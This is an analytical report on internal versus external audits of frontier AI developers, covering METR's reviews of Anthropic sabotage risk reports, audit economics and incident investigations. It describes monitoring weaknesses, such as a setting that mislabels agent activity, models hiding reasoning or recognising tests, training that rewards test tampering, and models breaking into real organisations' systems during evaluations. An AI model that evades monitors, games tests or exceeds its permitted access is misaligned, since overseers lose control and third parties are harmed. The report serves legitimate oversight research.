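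Liability is the hardest of these safeguards to set. The NTIA suggested that independent evaluation may depend on exposing auditors to liability while protecting researchers from it. An auditor that faces no liability may be careless. But if one lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit, the non-profit will avoid auditing the riskiest models, which most need an audit.

### The case for internal assessment

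The software industry group BSA argued in 2024 that internal assessments protect trade secrets and cost less than outside audits. Both points are reasonable, since an outside audit risks leaks and takes up engineers' time. Brundage and colleagues accept that a small company might abandon a product if it had to pay for even a basic audit.

The NTIA took a middle position in the same year. It supported requiring independent evaluation of high-risk AI where necessary, which would leave out most ordinary software. It also wanted the federal government to invest in the people, tools and access that evaluation requires, because demand for experts far exceeded supply.

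Since then, the largest developers have weakened the argument from secrecy by letting outside auditors in. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an auditor can study very sensitive information under agreed limits, although the public then sees less of the evidence. Cost also matters less for these companies, because even a level 2 audit is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. This autumn, six of them promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. BSA's argument remains stronger for a small firm with a low-risk product.

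Political interest has grown as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the non-profit warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might use a shallow audit as a defence after an accident.

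The shortage of auditors that worried the NTIA continues. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and few outside organisations could assemble such a team.

It is also unclear whether anyone can yet audit the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers rarely make precise claims about the danger of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test as described, but if nobody knows what a good score means, their verdict on the risk is mostly personal judgment. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence itself public so that many researchers can argue about it and develop better standards.

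## When is an internal audit more useful than an external one?

An internal audit is usually more useful to the developer because insiders are more likely to find faults. For people who cannot see the internal findings, an external audit is often more useful, since outside auditors are more likely to disclose the faults they find.

### An illustration with numbers

Let p be the chance that a new AI system has a serious fault, d the chance that an auditor finds the fault, and s the chance that a fault the auditor found stays hidden from the reader. Assume that auditors never raise false alarms. A reader then sees a clean report if the system is sound, if the auditor missed the fault, or if somebody withheld the finding. The chance that a system with a clean report has a serious fault is:

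p(1 − d(1 − s)) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − d(1 − s))]

The top line covers faulty systems with clean reports, and the bottom line covers all clean reports.

In an example with illustrative values, 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault (p = 0.2). Internal auditors find 80% of the faults and external auditors find 50%, because insiders have better access. The developer sees every finding, so for the developer s = 0. Half of the internal findings and 5% of the external ones never reach the public.

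| Reader | Audit | d | s | Clean reports | Faulty systems among them | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Internal | 0.8 | 0 | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Developer | External | 0.5 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Public | Internal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Public | External | 0.5 | 0.05 | 905 | 105 | 11.6% |
| Public | External, with the internal findings | 0.9 | 0.05 | 829 | 29 | 3.5% |

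The developer learns much more from the internal audit. The public learns slightly more from the external one, even though the external auditors miss more faults. The public learns the most when the external auditors also receive the internal findings. Together, the two groups find 180 of the 200 faults, and only 9 of those findings stay hidden from the public.

The public is better off with the internal audit if the company withholds fewer than about 65 of its 160 internal findings (an internal s of about 0.41). If the company withholds more than that, the external audit is better for the public.

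Nobody has measured s for AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they disclose, found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The other nine may have hidden their results or may never have run the tests, so this is not an estimate of s. The index suggests that companies might keep results secret because customers harmed by a risk the company had reported could sue.

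The value of s also depends on the reader. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a fault that appears only in an internal model has an s of 1 for the public and 0 for the board committee that receives the full findings. When s is 1, the formula returns p, so the public learns nothing from a clean report.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real auditors raise false alarms. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor's threshold affects how often a sound system fails or a faulty one passes. Suppose the internal auditors wrongly flagged 10% of the sound systems. The developer's risk after a clean report would rise only from 4.8% to 5.3%, but a third of the alarms would be false. Engineers who had spent weeks investigating false alarms might start to ignore the auditors.

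The 3.5% figure assumes the external auditors find half the faults the insiders missed. Outsiders who rely on the company's tests and explanations may miss the same faults. If they found nothing new, the public's risk would be 5.7%.

Outsiders can find new faults, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing a single software setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make monitoring much less likely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider without internal access would probably have missed it too.

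The arithmetic also assumes that every fault the company hides remains in the system, although the company may quietly correct some of them. If it corrected all of them, the public's risk after a clean internal report would be 4.3% instead of 13.0%. Correcting about 18% would be enough to make the internal audit better for the public, but outsiders usually cannot check whether the company has done so.

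A report written after corrections should explain what was wrong. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing test results from before and after a company adds safeguards, because either set alone is incomplete. METR published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

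A company can hide its records from an external auditor. If this lowered the external auditor's d below about 0.42, the public would be better off with the internal audit. Hiding records also weakens the combined audit. If the company shared only half its internal findings with the external auditors, the public's risk would be 7.7% instead of 3.5%.

Records can be incomplete even when a company doesn't outright refuse to share them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company with notice of an audit can choose which documents to prepare, and that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Interviews help because, as Von Arx told NPR, employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

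### Auditors respond to incentives

The arithmetic treats d and s as fixed, but both depend on how hard an auditor looks and whether the auditor has an incentive to report honestly. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) uses game theory to model shareholders who rely on auditors to check on a manager. The model assumes that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but do not collude. It finds that the best contract may include random external audits. This supports using internal audits for routine work and adding unpredictable external ones.

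Khalil and Lawarree (2006) are more pessimistic: in their model, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even if the penalties for fraud are severe. In the illustration above, a clean internal report still reduces the public's risk from 20% to 13.0%. The illustration may be too generous to internal audits, because it assumes that auditors keep looking hard even when the company hides half of what they find.

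*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misreporting a finding from accepting payment to stop looking. Misreporting raises s, and not looking lowers d. Not looking may be harder to expose because it leaves no hidden finding for a whistleblower to reveal.

*The Auditor and the Firm* (2005) challenges the assumption that external auditors are honest. It was prompted by scandals in which companies cheated investors, often with help from external auditors. If external auditors hid 20% of their findings instead of 5%, the public's risk would be 13.0%, the same as after an internal audit.

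Preventing collusion can also cost more than it is worth. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter bribery, the principal must reward both kinds for refusing bribes. Tolerating some collusion is sometimes cheaper, although it weakens deterrence.

Larger fines for the company may not help either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies one AI system auditing another, discusses this "paradox of penalties". In a simple version, a company decides whether to break a rule while an auditor decides whether to inspect. If an inspection costs the auditor 1 unit and catching a violation earns 10, inspecting breaks even when the company breaks the rule 10% of the time. A larger fine lets the auditor inspect less often, but the violation rate stays at 10%. The rate falls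 only if inspections become cheaper for the auditor or catching a violation earns the auditor more.

Paying auditors only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, however, if companies can see how good their auditors are. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators choose whether to invest in good detection and AI companies respond to that choice. Good detection makes companies behave safely, which leaves no bounties to cover the cost of the investment, so regulators stop investing. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments instead pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This requires a government that can discover what the regulators missed.

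These models identify incentives that matter, but none of them supplies realistic values of d and s for AI auditors.

### Conditions that favour an internal audit

An internal audit is most useful when its readers work inside the company and can act on the findings. Early design choices, for example, are easiest to change before the company builds the rest of the system. External auditors often arrive after the company has made those choices.

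An internal audit is also more useful when a system changes quickly. Developers keep retraining their models and giving them new tools and permissions, so a copy prepared for outside testing soon goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues see this as a reason to keep outside assessors inside the company continuously. Few assessors have such an arrangement yet, but employees can check each change in the meantime.

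Outside assessors do not necessarily increase the risk of leaked trade secrets, which weakens one reason to prefer an internal audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor who must wait before joining a competitor could in some respects pose less risk than an employee who can move there directly.

When audit criteria are still being developed, an internal audit is more useful for improving the product. Internal auditors can try a test, learn that it measures the wrong thing, and change it with the engineers the same day. But if nobody has agreed on a standard, a company can also choose the one that makes it look best.

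*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), however, treats secrecy and immature criteria as reasons to give public bodies a larger role. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and finds that public bodies tend to do more of the work when risks are uncertain, information is sensitive, verification is expensive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. It recommends letting a company choose its own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. This advice concerns audits that regulators require. An engineer who needs to know whether to change a test can still learn more from a colleague than from an external auditor.

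### Conditions that favour an external audit

A company's public claim needs an external audit because the company benefits when people believe it. The company should also commit to the audit before it knows whether the results will be good. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. Readers would then see mostly favourable reports and have to guess why other systems had no report.

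An external auditor is also the better choice when the company is under strong commercial pressure, provided it cannot easily replace an auditor who reports bad news. The same is true when the audit checks legal compliance, because employees who admit a breach may expose the company to a fine.

External audits are also valuable when the harm would fall on people outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any developer employs. These outside testers are also more diverse than developers, who often differ from the people most affected by AI.

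Other industries broadly follow this pattern. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved in every step of American aviation audits, while private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices. But they studied who does the auditing and did not directly measure how well it works.

### Changing a training run

Suppose that during a training run, engineers suspect some coding exercises are teaching a model to tamper with its tests instead of writing good code. An internal audit is more useful for deciding whether to stop the run and replace the exercises, because the run may end before an outside team has signed a contract.

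If the engineers would accept a risk of up to 10%, they could continue the run after a clean internal report, which leaves a 4.8% risk. A clean external report leaves an 11.1% risk, so they would have to stop the run whatever the external auditors reported.

An audit that starts only after the model is finished can also miss a problem. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 which found that the share of cases where the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They warn that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can appear during training and then disappear from view.

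In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development.

Insiders can also miss such problems. Anthropic reviews its training exercises for dangerous incentives, but Charnock and colleagues report that some flawed exercises still got through and that Anthropic has not measured how well the review works. An external auditor could test that review every few months without approving each change.

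### Releasing a model

A release affects people inside and outside the company, so it can justify both kinds of audit. The 4.8% figure assumes that the decision-maker sees every internal finding. If executives kept 20% of the findings from the board, the board's risk after a clean internal report would be 8.3%. That is still below the 11.1% left by an external audit, but the board wouldn't know which findings were missing.

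Suppose the board does see everything and adds an external audit. If the auditors found half the faults the insiders missed, the board's remaining risk would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. OpenAI similarly says that it uses outside testers because they protect against "self-confirmation" and help inform release decisions.

Whether the second audit is worth its cost depends on how much harm a fault could cause. After a clean internal report, the second audit has about a 2.4% chance of catching a serious fault. If releasing the faulty model would cause $100 million of harm, the audit would prevent $2.4 million of harm on average, assuming the company fixes any fault the audit finds. That is well above the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit of a frontier developer. If the harm were only $10 million, the average benefit would be $240,000, less than the audit's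 cost.

The company may not bear all of the harm. If it would pay only a tenth of the $100 million, its own average benefit would also be $240,000, and it would have a financial reason to skip an audit that is worthwhile for society. This is an argument for requiring external audits when people outside the company would bear most of the damage.

### Telling a regulator that the company followed its safety framework

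A regulator checking a company's claim about its past conduct has good reason to want an external audit, because the company benefits if the regulator believes the claim. Speed also matters less than it does for an audit during a training run, because the conduct has already happened. But internal auditors may have watched the company make the relevant decisions, so the external auditor should use their work.

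One way to combine internal and external audits is to separate collecting evidence from judging it. Stein and colleagues report that in cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, internal staff and public bodies both collect evidence, but public bodies judge it. A frontier developer's internal auditors could likewise gather release decisions, test results and records of exceptions to the safety framework. An external auditor could then check a sample against the original records, interview staff and report to the regulator.

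METR has already used some internal findings this way. Its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report drew on a draft of an internal review, five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR was assessing an argument about risk, and a compliance audit would need more complete records.

The external auditor must also check that the company has handed over all its internal findings. It could ask the internal auditors what they reported, compare their answers with the findings it received, and tell the regulator about anything the company refused to provide.

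## How does an internal audit serve as a dry run for outside review?

A company that expects an outside audit can first audit itself using the same questions. Its employees may then find missing records and weak arguments early enough to deal with them, and the outside auditors can spend less time collecting basic facts. Anthropic has prepared for several outside reviews since 2025, and the published results include mistakes that the company found only because an outsider asked questions.

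### The rehearsal step by step

An outside auditor might want a developer to confirm that it never penalised a model for what the model wrote in its chain of thought. After Google accidentally applied such a penalty, a model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts without taking fewer.

The internal auditors start with the outside reviewer's criteria, exactly as the reviewer worded them. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned penalties on the chain of thought. Another was that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

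Next, the auditors gather evidence. For the question about penalties, they need the training code, a log of what the scoring process received, and interviews with the engineers who built it. A company that has followed a procedure such as SMACTR will already have some of this evidence in its design history file. The auditors should collect the original records as well as any manager's summary, because the outsider may want to trace the answer to its source.

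Someone who did not write the company's answer then tries to prove it wrong. They might inspect samples from every stage of training, or look for penalties that affected the reasoning indirectly because the scoring process covered the whole transcript.

If the auditors find such a penalty, the engineers can repair the code before they train the next model. The repair does not undo the penalty's effect on the finished model, so the company must also correct its answer. It must then recheck any conclusion that depended on the original answer, such as a claim that monitors would notice the model planning sabotage.

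Some questions will stay open, for example because the logs from two weeks of training are missing. The auditors record each gap, how it might affect the conclusion, and who is responsible for resolving it.

Finally, the company gives the outside reviewer the file, which should contain the original answer, the evidence, the tests, the corrections, the open questions and a list of anything withheld. The original answer is easy to leave out once somebody has corrected it, but it shows the reviewer how accurately the company judged itself before anyone checked.

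### What an outside auditor may rely on

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust a client's internal auditors. International Standard on Auditing 610 (ISA 610) governs this decision in many countries, and AS 2605, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, governs it for audits of listed companies in the United States. Neither standard covers AI audits, but outside AI auditors face the same decision.

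Under ISA 610, an external auditor may use internal auditors' work only if the internal auditors are competent, work systematically and have enough standing in the company to be objective. The external auditor must also test the work, which includes repeating some of it. Under AS 2605, the external auditor should similarly re-examine some of the items the internal auditors checked, or examine similar ones.

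The more risk or judgment a question involves, the less both standards allow the external auditor to rely on the internal auditors' work. Under AS 2605, that work may be almost enough for a simple matter, such as whether the company owns the equipment it bought that year. For a high-risk matter, such as an asset value that depends heavily on estimates, the external auditor must also do some direct testing. In either case, the external auditor alone is responsible for the final opinion.

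By analogy, an outside AI auditor could accept an internal count of the test runs that had internet access, after recounting part of it. Deciding whether a model is hiding its goals takes far more judgment, so the outside auditor should investigate that directly.

AI developers would struggle to meet ISA 610's objectivity requirement because, as far as their published frameworks show, none has an internal audit function for AI risk controls. An outside auditor who applied the standard strictly might therefore have to redo most of the work.

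### Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report describes the work as practice, because Anthropic's safety policy would require a similar argument for more capable models. The company wanted to try out both the argument and a process for reviewing it.

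Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. Much of it was asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anybody would respond. The report covered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Staff discovered that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of these routes. An outsider could easily have missed this, because it depended on the details of Anthropic's systems.

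The exercise came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which had been public since May. Bowman hopes to produce later reports much faster.

Two groups reviewed the drafts. According to Bowman, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had access to the same information as the team that wrote the report, checked the report's facts and analysed many of the results independently. METR received the report with and without its redactions, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. It also received a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review, so it could see which arguments insiders already doubted.

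Both groups agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but criticised parts of the argument. METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so a plan for serious sabotage would probably leave visible signs. METR objected that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be a complex task, because a model could learn during training never to write about the goal, without having to plan how to conceal it. METR still thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because its abilities were limited.

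METR also questioned whether Anthropic's alignment audit would catch a subtle fault. Anthropic pointed to exercises in which auditors had found faults that researchers planted in a model, including the hidden objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used. METR was not surprised by these successes, because the planted behaviours were broad and easy to trigger and some auditors could search the training data. Finding such faults is weak evidence that an audit would catch rare or sophisticated ones.

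### A wrong answer on the checklist

In its first response to METR's checklist, Anthropic described the training pressure on the chain of thought as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic attributes the error to internal miscommunications that became clear only in response to METR's questions. It also credits METR with speeding up some changes in Anthropic's practices.

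The Stress-Testing Team had the access it needed to find this error, so access alone was not enough. Colleagues may share a belief about how their company trains its models and see no reason to check it. METR had no such belief and needed a definite answer for its own analysis.

Anthropic's new practices did not prevent the later training errors that Redwood Research described. An outside review can correct a false answer about one model, but someone inside the company has to keep checking that the corrected answer is still true of the next model.

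METR saw but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic used these estimates to argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap beyond earlier models. METR also had to take Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of the safety policy related to sabotage.

METR tried to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but one person is unlikely to know enough about training, monitoring and security to confirm all the answers.

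### The reviews of 2026

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and nobody could have had that evidence before the release.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections. First, the results of Anthropic's alignment tests might look reassuring because the model recognised them as tests. Second, Anthropic's main evidence that the model's autonomous abilities were limited was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities.

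Anthropic and METR settled some other points privately. For instance, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Employees had checked those environments by hand and found that they did not seem more worrying than the rest, and METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

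Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. A thorough internal audit would document both disclosures before the outside reviewer asked. Readers would also benefit from finding them in the company's own report instead of learning about them from METR.

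In its May review of the section on automated research, METR found a simpler mistake. Anthropic's summary of its employee survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". A colleague with the original responses could have caught this in minutes, and one answer can matter in a small survey. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the model could not automate research, because METR's own evaluations and the model's public record also suggested this.

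Better access does not settle every disagreement. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. An internal auditor who finds such evidence should record the competing interpretations instead of choosing one to make the file look complete.

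All these reviews started from Anthropic's evidence or examined Anthropic alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A company has less control over an assessment like this because it does not write the argument that the outsiders examine. Its best preparation is to keep complete records and know where they are.

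### How a rehearsal can mislead

A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare for those and nothing else. It could collect strong evidence for every item on METR's checklist while ignoring a danger the checklist leaves out. METR partly guards against this by including a request that the company confirm it has withheld nothing essential. Unannounced follow-up questions are a better defence. The wrong answer about training pressure came to light because METR went beyond the checklist.

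Correcting faults before the review can also hide how many there were. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms, the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The final documents therefore describe a better report than the one METR first received, and readers know this only because METR gave both sets of figures.

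In 2026, METR reviewed the original and revised reports separately, which made the changes between them easier to see. A company can do the same internally by saving a dated copy of its first draft, so that an auditor can distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to make the record look better.

Fear of lawsuits can keep findings out of the record. If a model later harms somebody, an internal memo about the fault may help the injured person show that the company knew. Managers may therefore discuss faults only in meetings, or ask lawyers to direct the audit, hoping that courts will treat its findings as confidential legal advice.

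Either choice defeats much of the purpose of a dry run. An outside auditor cannot test a finding that exists only in somebody's memory, and the engineers who inherit the system may repeat the fault. Having no record is also legally risky, because the company has trouble proving it took the problem seriously. A reasonable compromise is to keep the facts, tests and corrections in the audit file and put legal advice about them in a separate document. It is unclear how often AI developers avoid written findings, because doing so successfully would leave little evidence.

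### A search prompted by a competitor

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

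An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not detected the activity either. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

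These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so an outsider with limited access would have had little chance of finding them. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Random samples work well for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but finding a rare event usually requires searching all the records, which Anthropic held.

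In a letter to Anthropic, published by the office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that the company began searching its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic acknowledges that the two companies could have checked for internet access before testing, monitored the tests as they ran, and read the logs more thoroughly. An internal auditor could have asked for any of these checks without waiting for a competitor to disclose a failure.

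Anthropic's records did not cover everything its models had done, either. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for those tests. Outsiders who run their own tests have records that an internal search may miss.

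### The fourth incident

In September, Anthropic reported that its July search, which had relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Employees discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When they searched the missed transcripts, they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026 during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

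Preparing the file exposed an error before METR began its investigation, which is good evidence for the value of a dry run. The discovery also complicates METR's March review of Opus 4.6, in which METR took some reassurance from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict METR's statement, because it happened in a test and involved an earlier version of the model. But Anthropic did not yet know about it, so it could not have told METR. In 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that claims to have found none would be more convincing.

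After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of such a search. A method that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about once in 16 attempts. What a model writes can also mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most serious incident, in which the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning. The scan of 481 million transcripts used a different procedure and may not have this weakness, but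 an outside investigator would have good reason to check.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Publishing quickly let other developers check their own tests, but the July account would have been more accurate if it had left the question of the models' motives open.

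The longer investigation uncovered a decision that an outsider could hardly have known about. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits and one without, and released the one without. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. An audit file for a release should include the versions the company rejected and the reasons, because the released model's scores look different when compared with those of a slightly safer alternative.

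Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. The company has since added tests based on the incidents but expects other gaps remain. Newer models may do well on the added tests and still fail in a situation nobody has thought to simulate.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can check whether Anthropic's search missed anything. It may also speak to employees, and Anthropic will let them share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. These terms are a considerable improvement on those of the 2025 review, in which METR interviewed one employee and relied on Anthropic to choose most of the documents.

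The members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's findings in full, and by what date. They also complained that the company had refused to provide information they requested. METR has published a brief investigation of OpenAI's incident, but no report on Anthropic's incidents appears to have come out by early December. For now, the count of four depends on Anthropic's own search.

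## What evidence is there that audits change what organisations do?

Anthropic changed some of its practices after METR questioned its sabotage report, but nobody knows what the company would have done without the review. To measure an audit's effect, researchers need a comparison, such as similar organisations that had no audit or a different kind of audit, and studies of AI audits seldom have one. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on external auditors and industrial pollution in India.

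### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

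Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants, randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years, and left the rest in the ordinary one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
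- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The ordinary system produced very inaccurate reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but when the engineers measured a sample of these plants, 59% of their readings were above it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' figures, about 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

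Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that discharged their water without further treatment averaged 191.

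Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the ordinary audit system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

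The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started. The experiment compares two kinds of commissioned external audit, and both groups of plants had to submit audits, so it does not measure the effect of having an audit at all. It also does not test internal audits.

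The repeat measurements would be hard for AI auditors to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but two competent auditors may disagree about how to measure deception in a model. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and it cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. A company would have much less reason to change if the authority receiving an honest report never acted on it.

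### Naming companies in public

Unsolicited audits often lack a regulator's backing and rely on publicity instead. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, and the audit named the companies that sold it.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies named in the *Gender Shades* audit and also tested companies it had not covered. The named companies had improved, and they did better on darker-skinned women than the others. Birhane and colleagues cite this as evidence that *Gender Shades* led to meaningful improvements in products already in use. They also conclude that a company is more likely to respond when an audit names it and makes specific demands.

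This comparison is more relevant to AI audits than the Gujarat experiment, but it is much weaker evidence of causation. It covers only a few companies, and the named ones were not chosen at random. The unnamed companies also had no score from the original audit, so the follow-up could not show whether they had improved more slowly or started out worse. Publicity about biased face recognition could have influenced them too, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

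Better accuracy on photographs of darker-skinned women helps customers whom the software used to misclassify, but a company can achieve it without fixing anything the auditor did not measure.

### New York's hiring law

New York City tried to make external audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The head of the city department that enforces the law described these duties to a city council committee (Mayuga, 2025).

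Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

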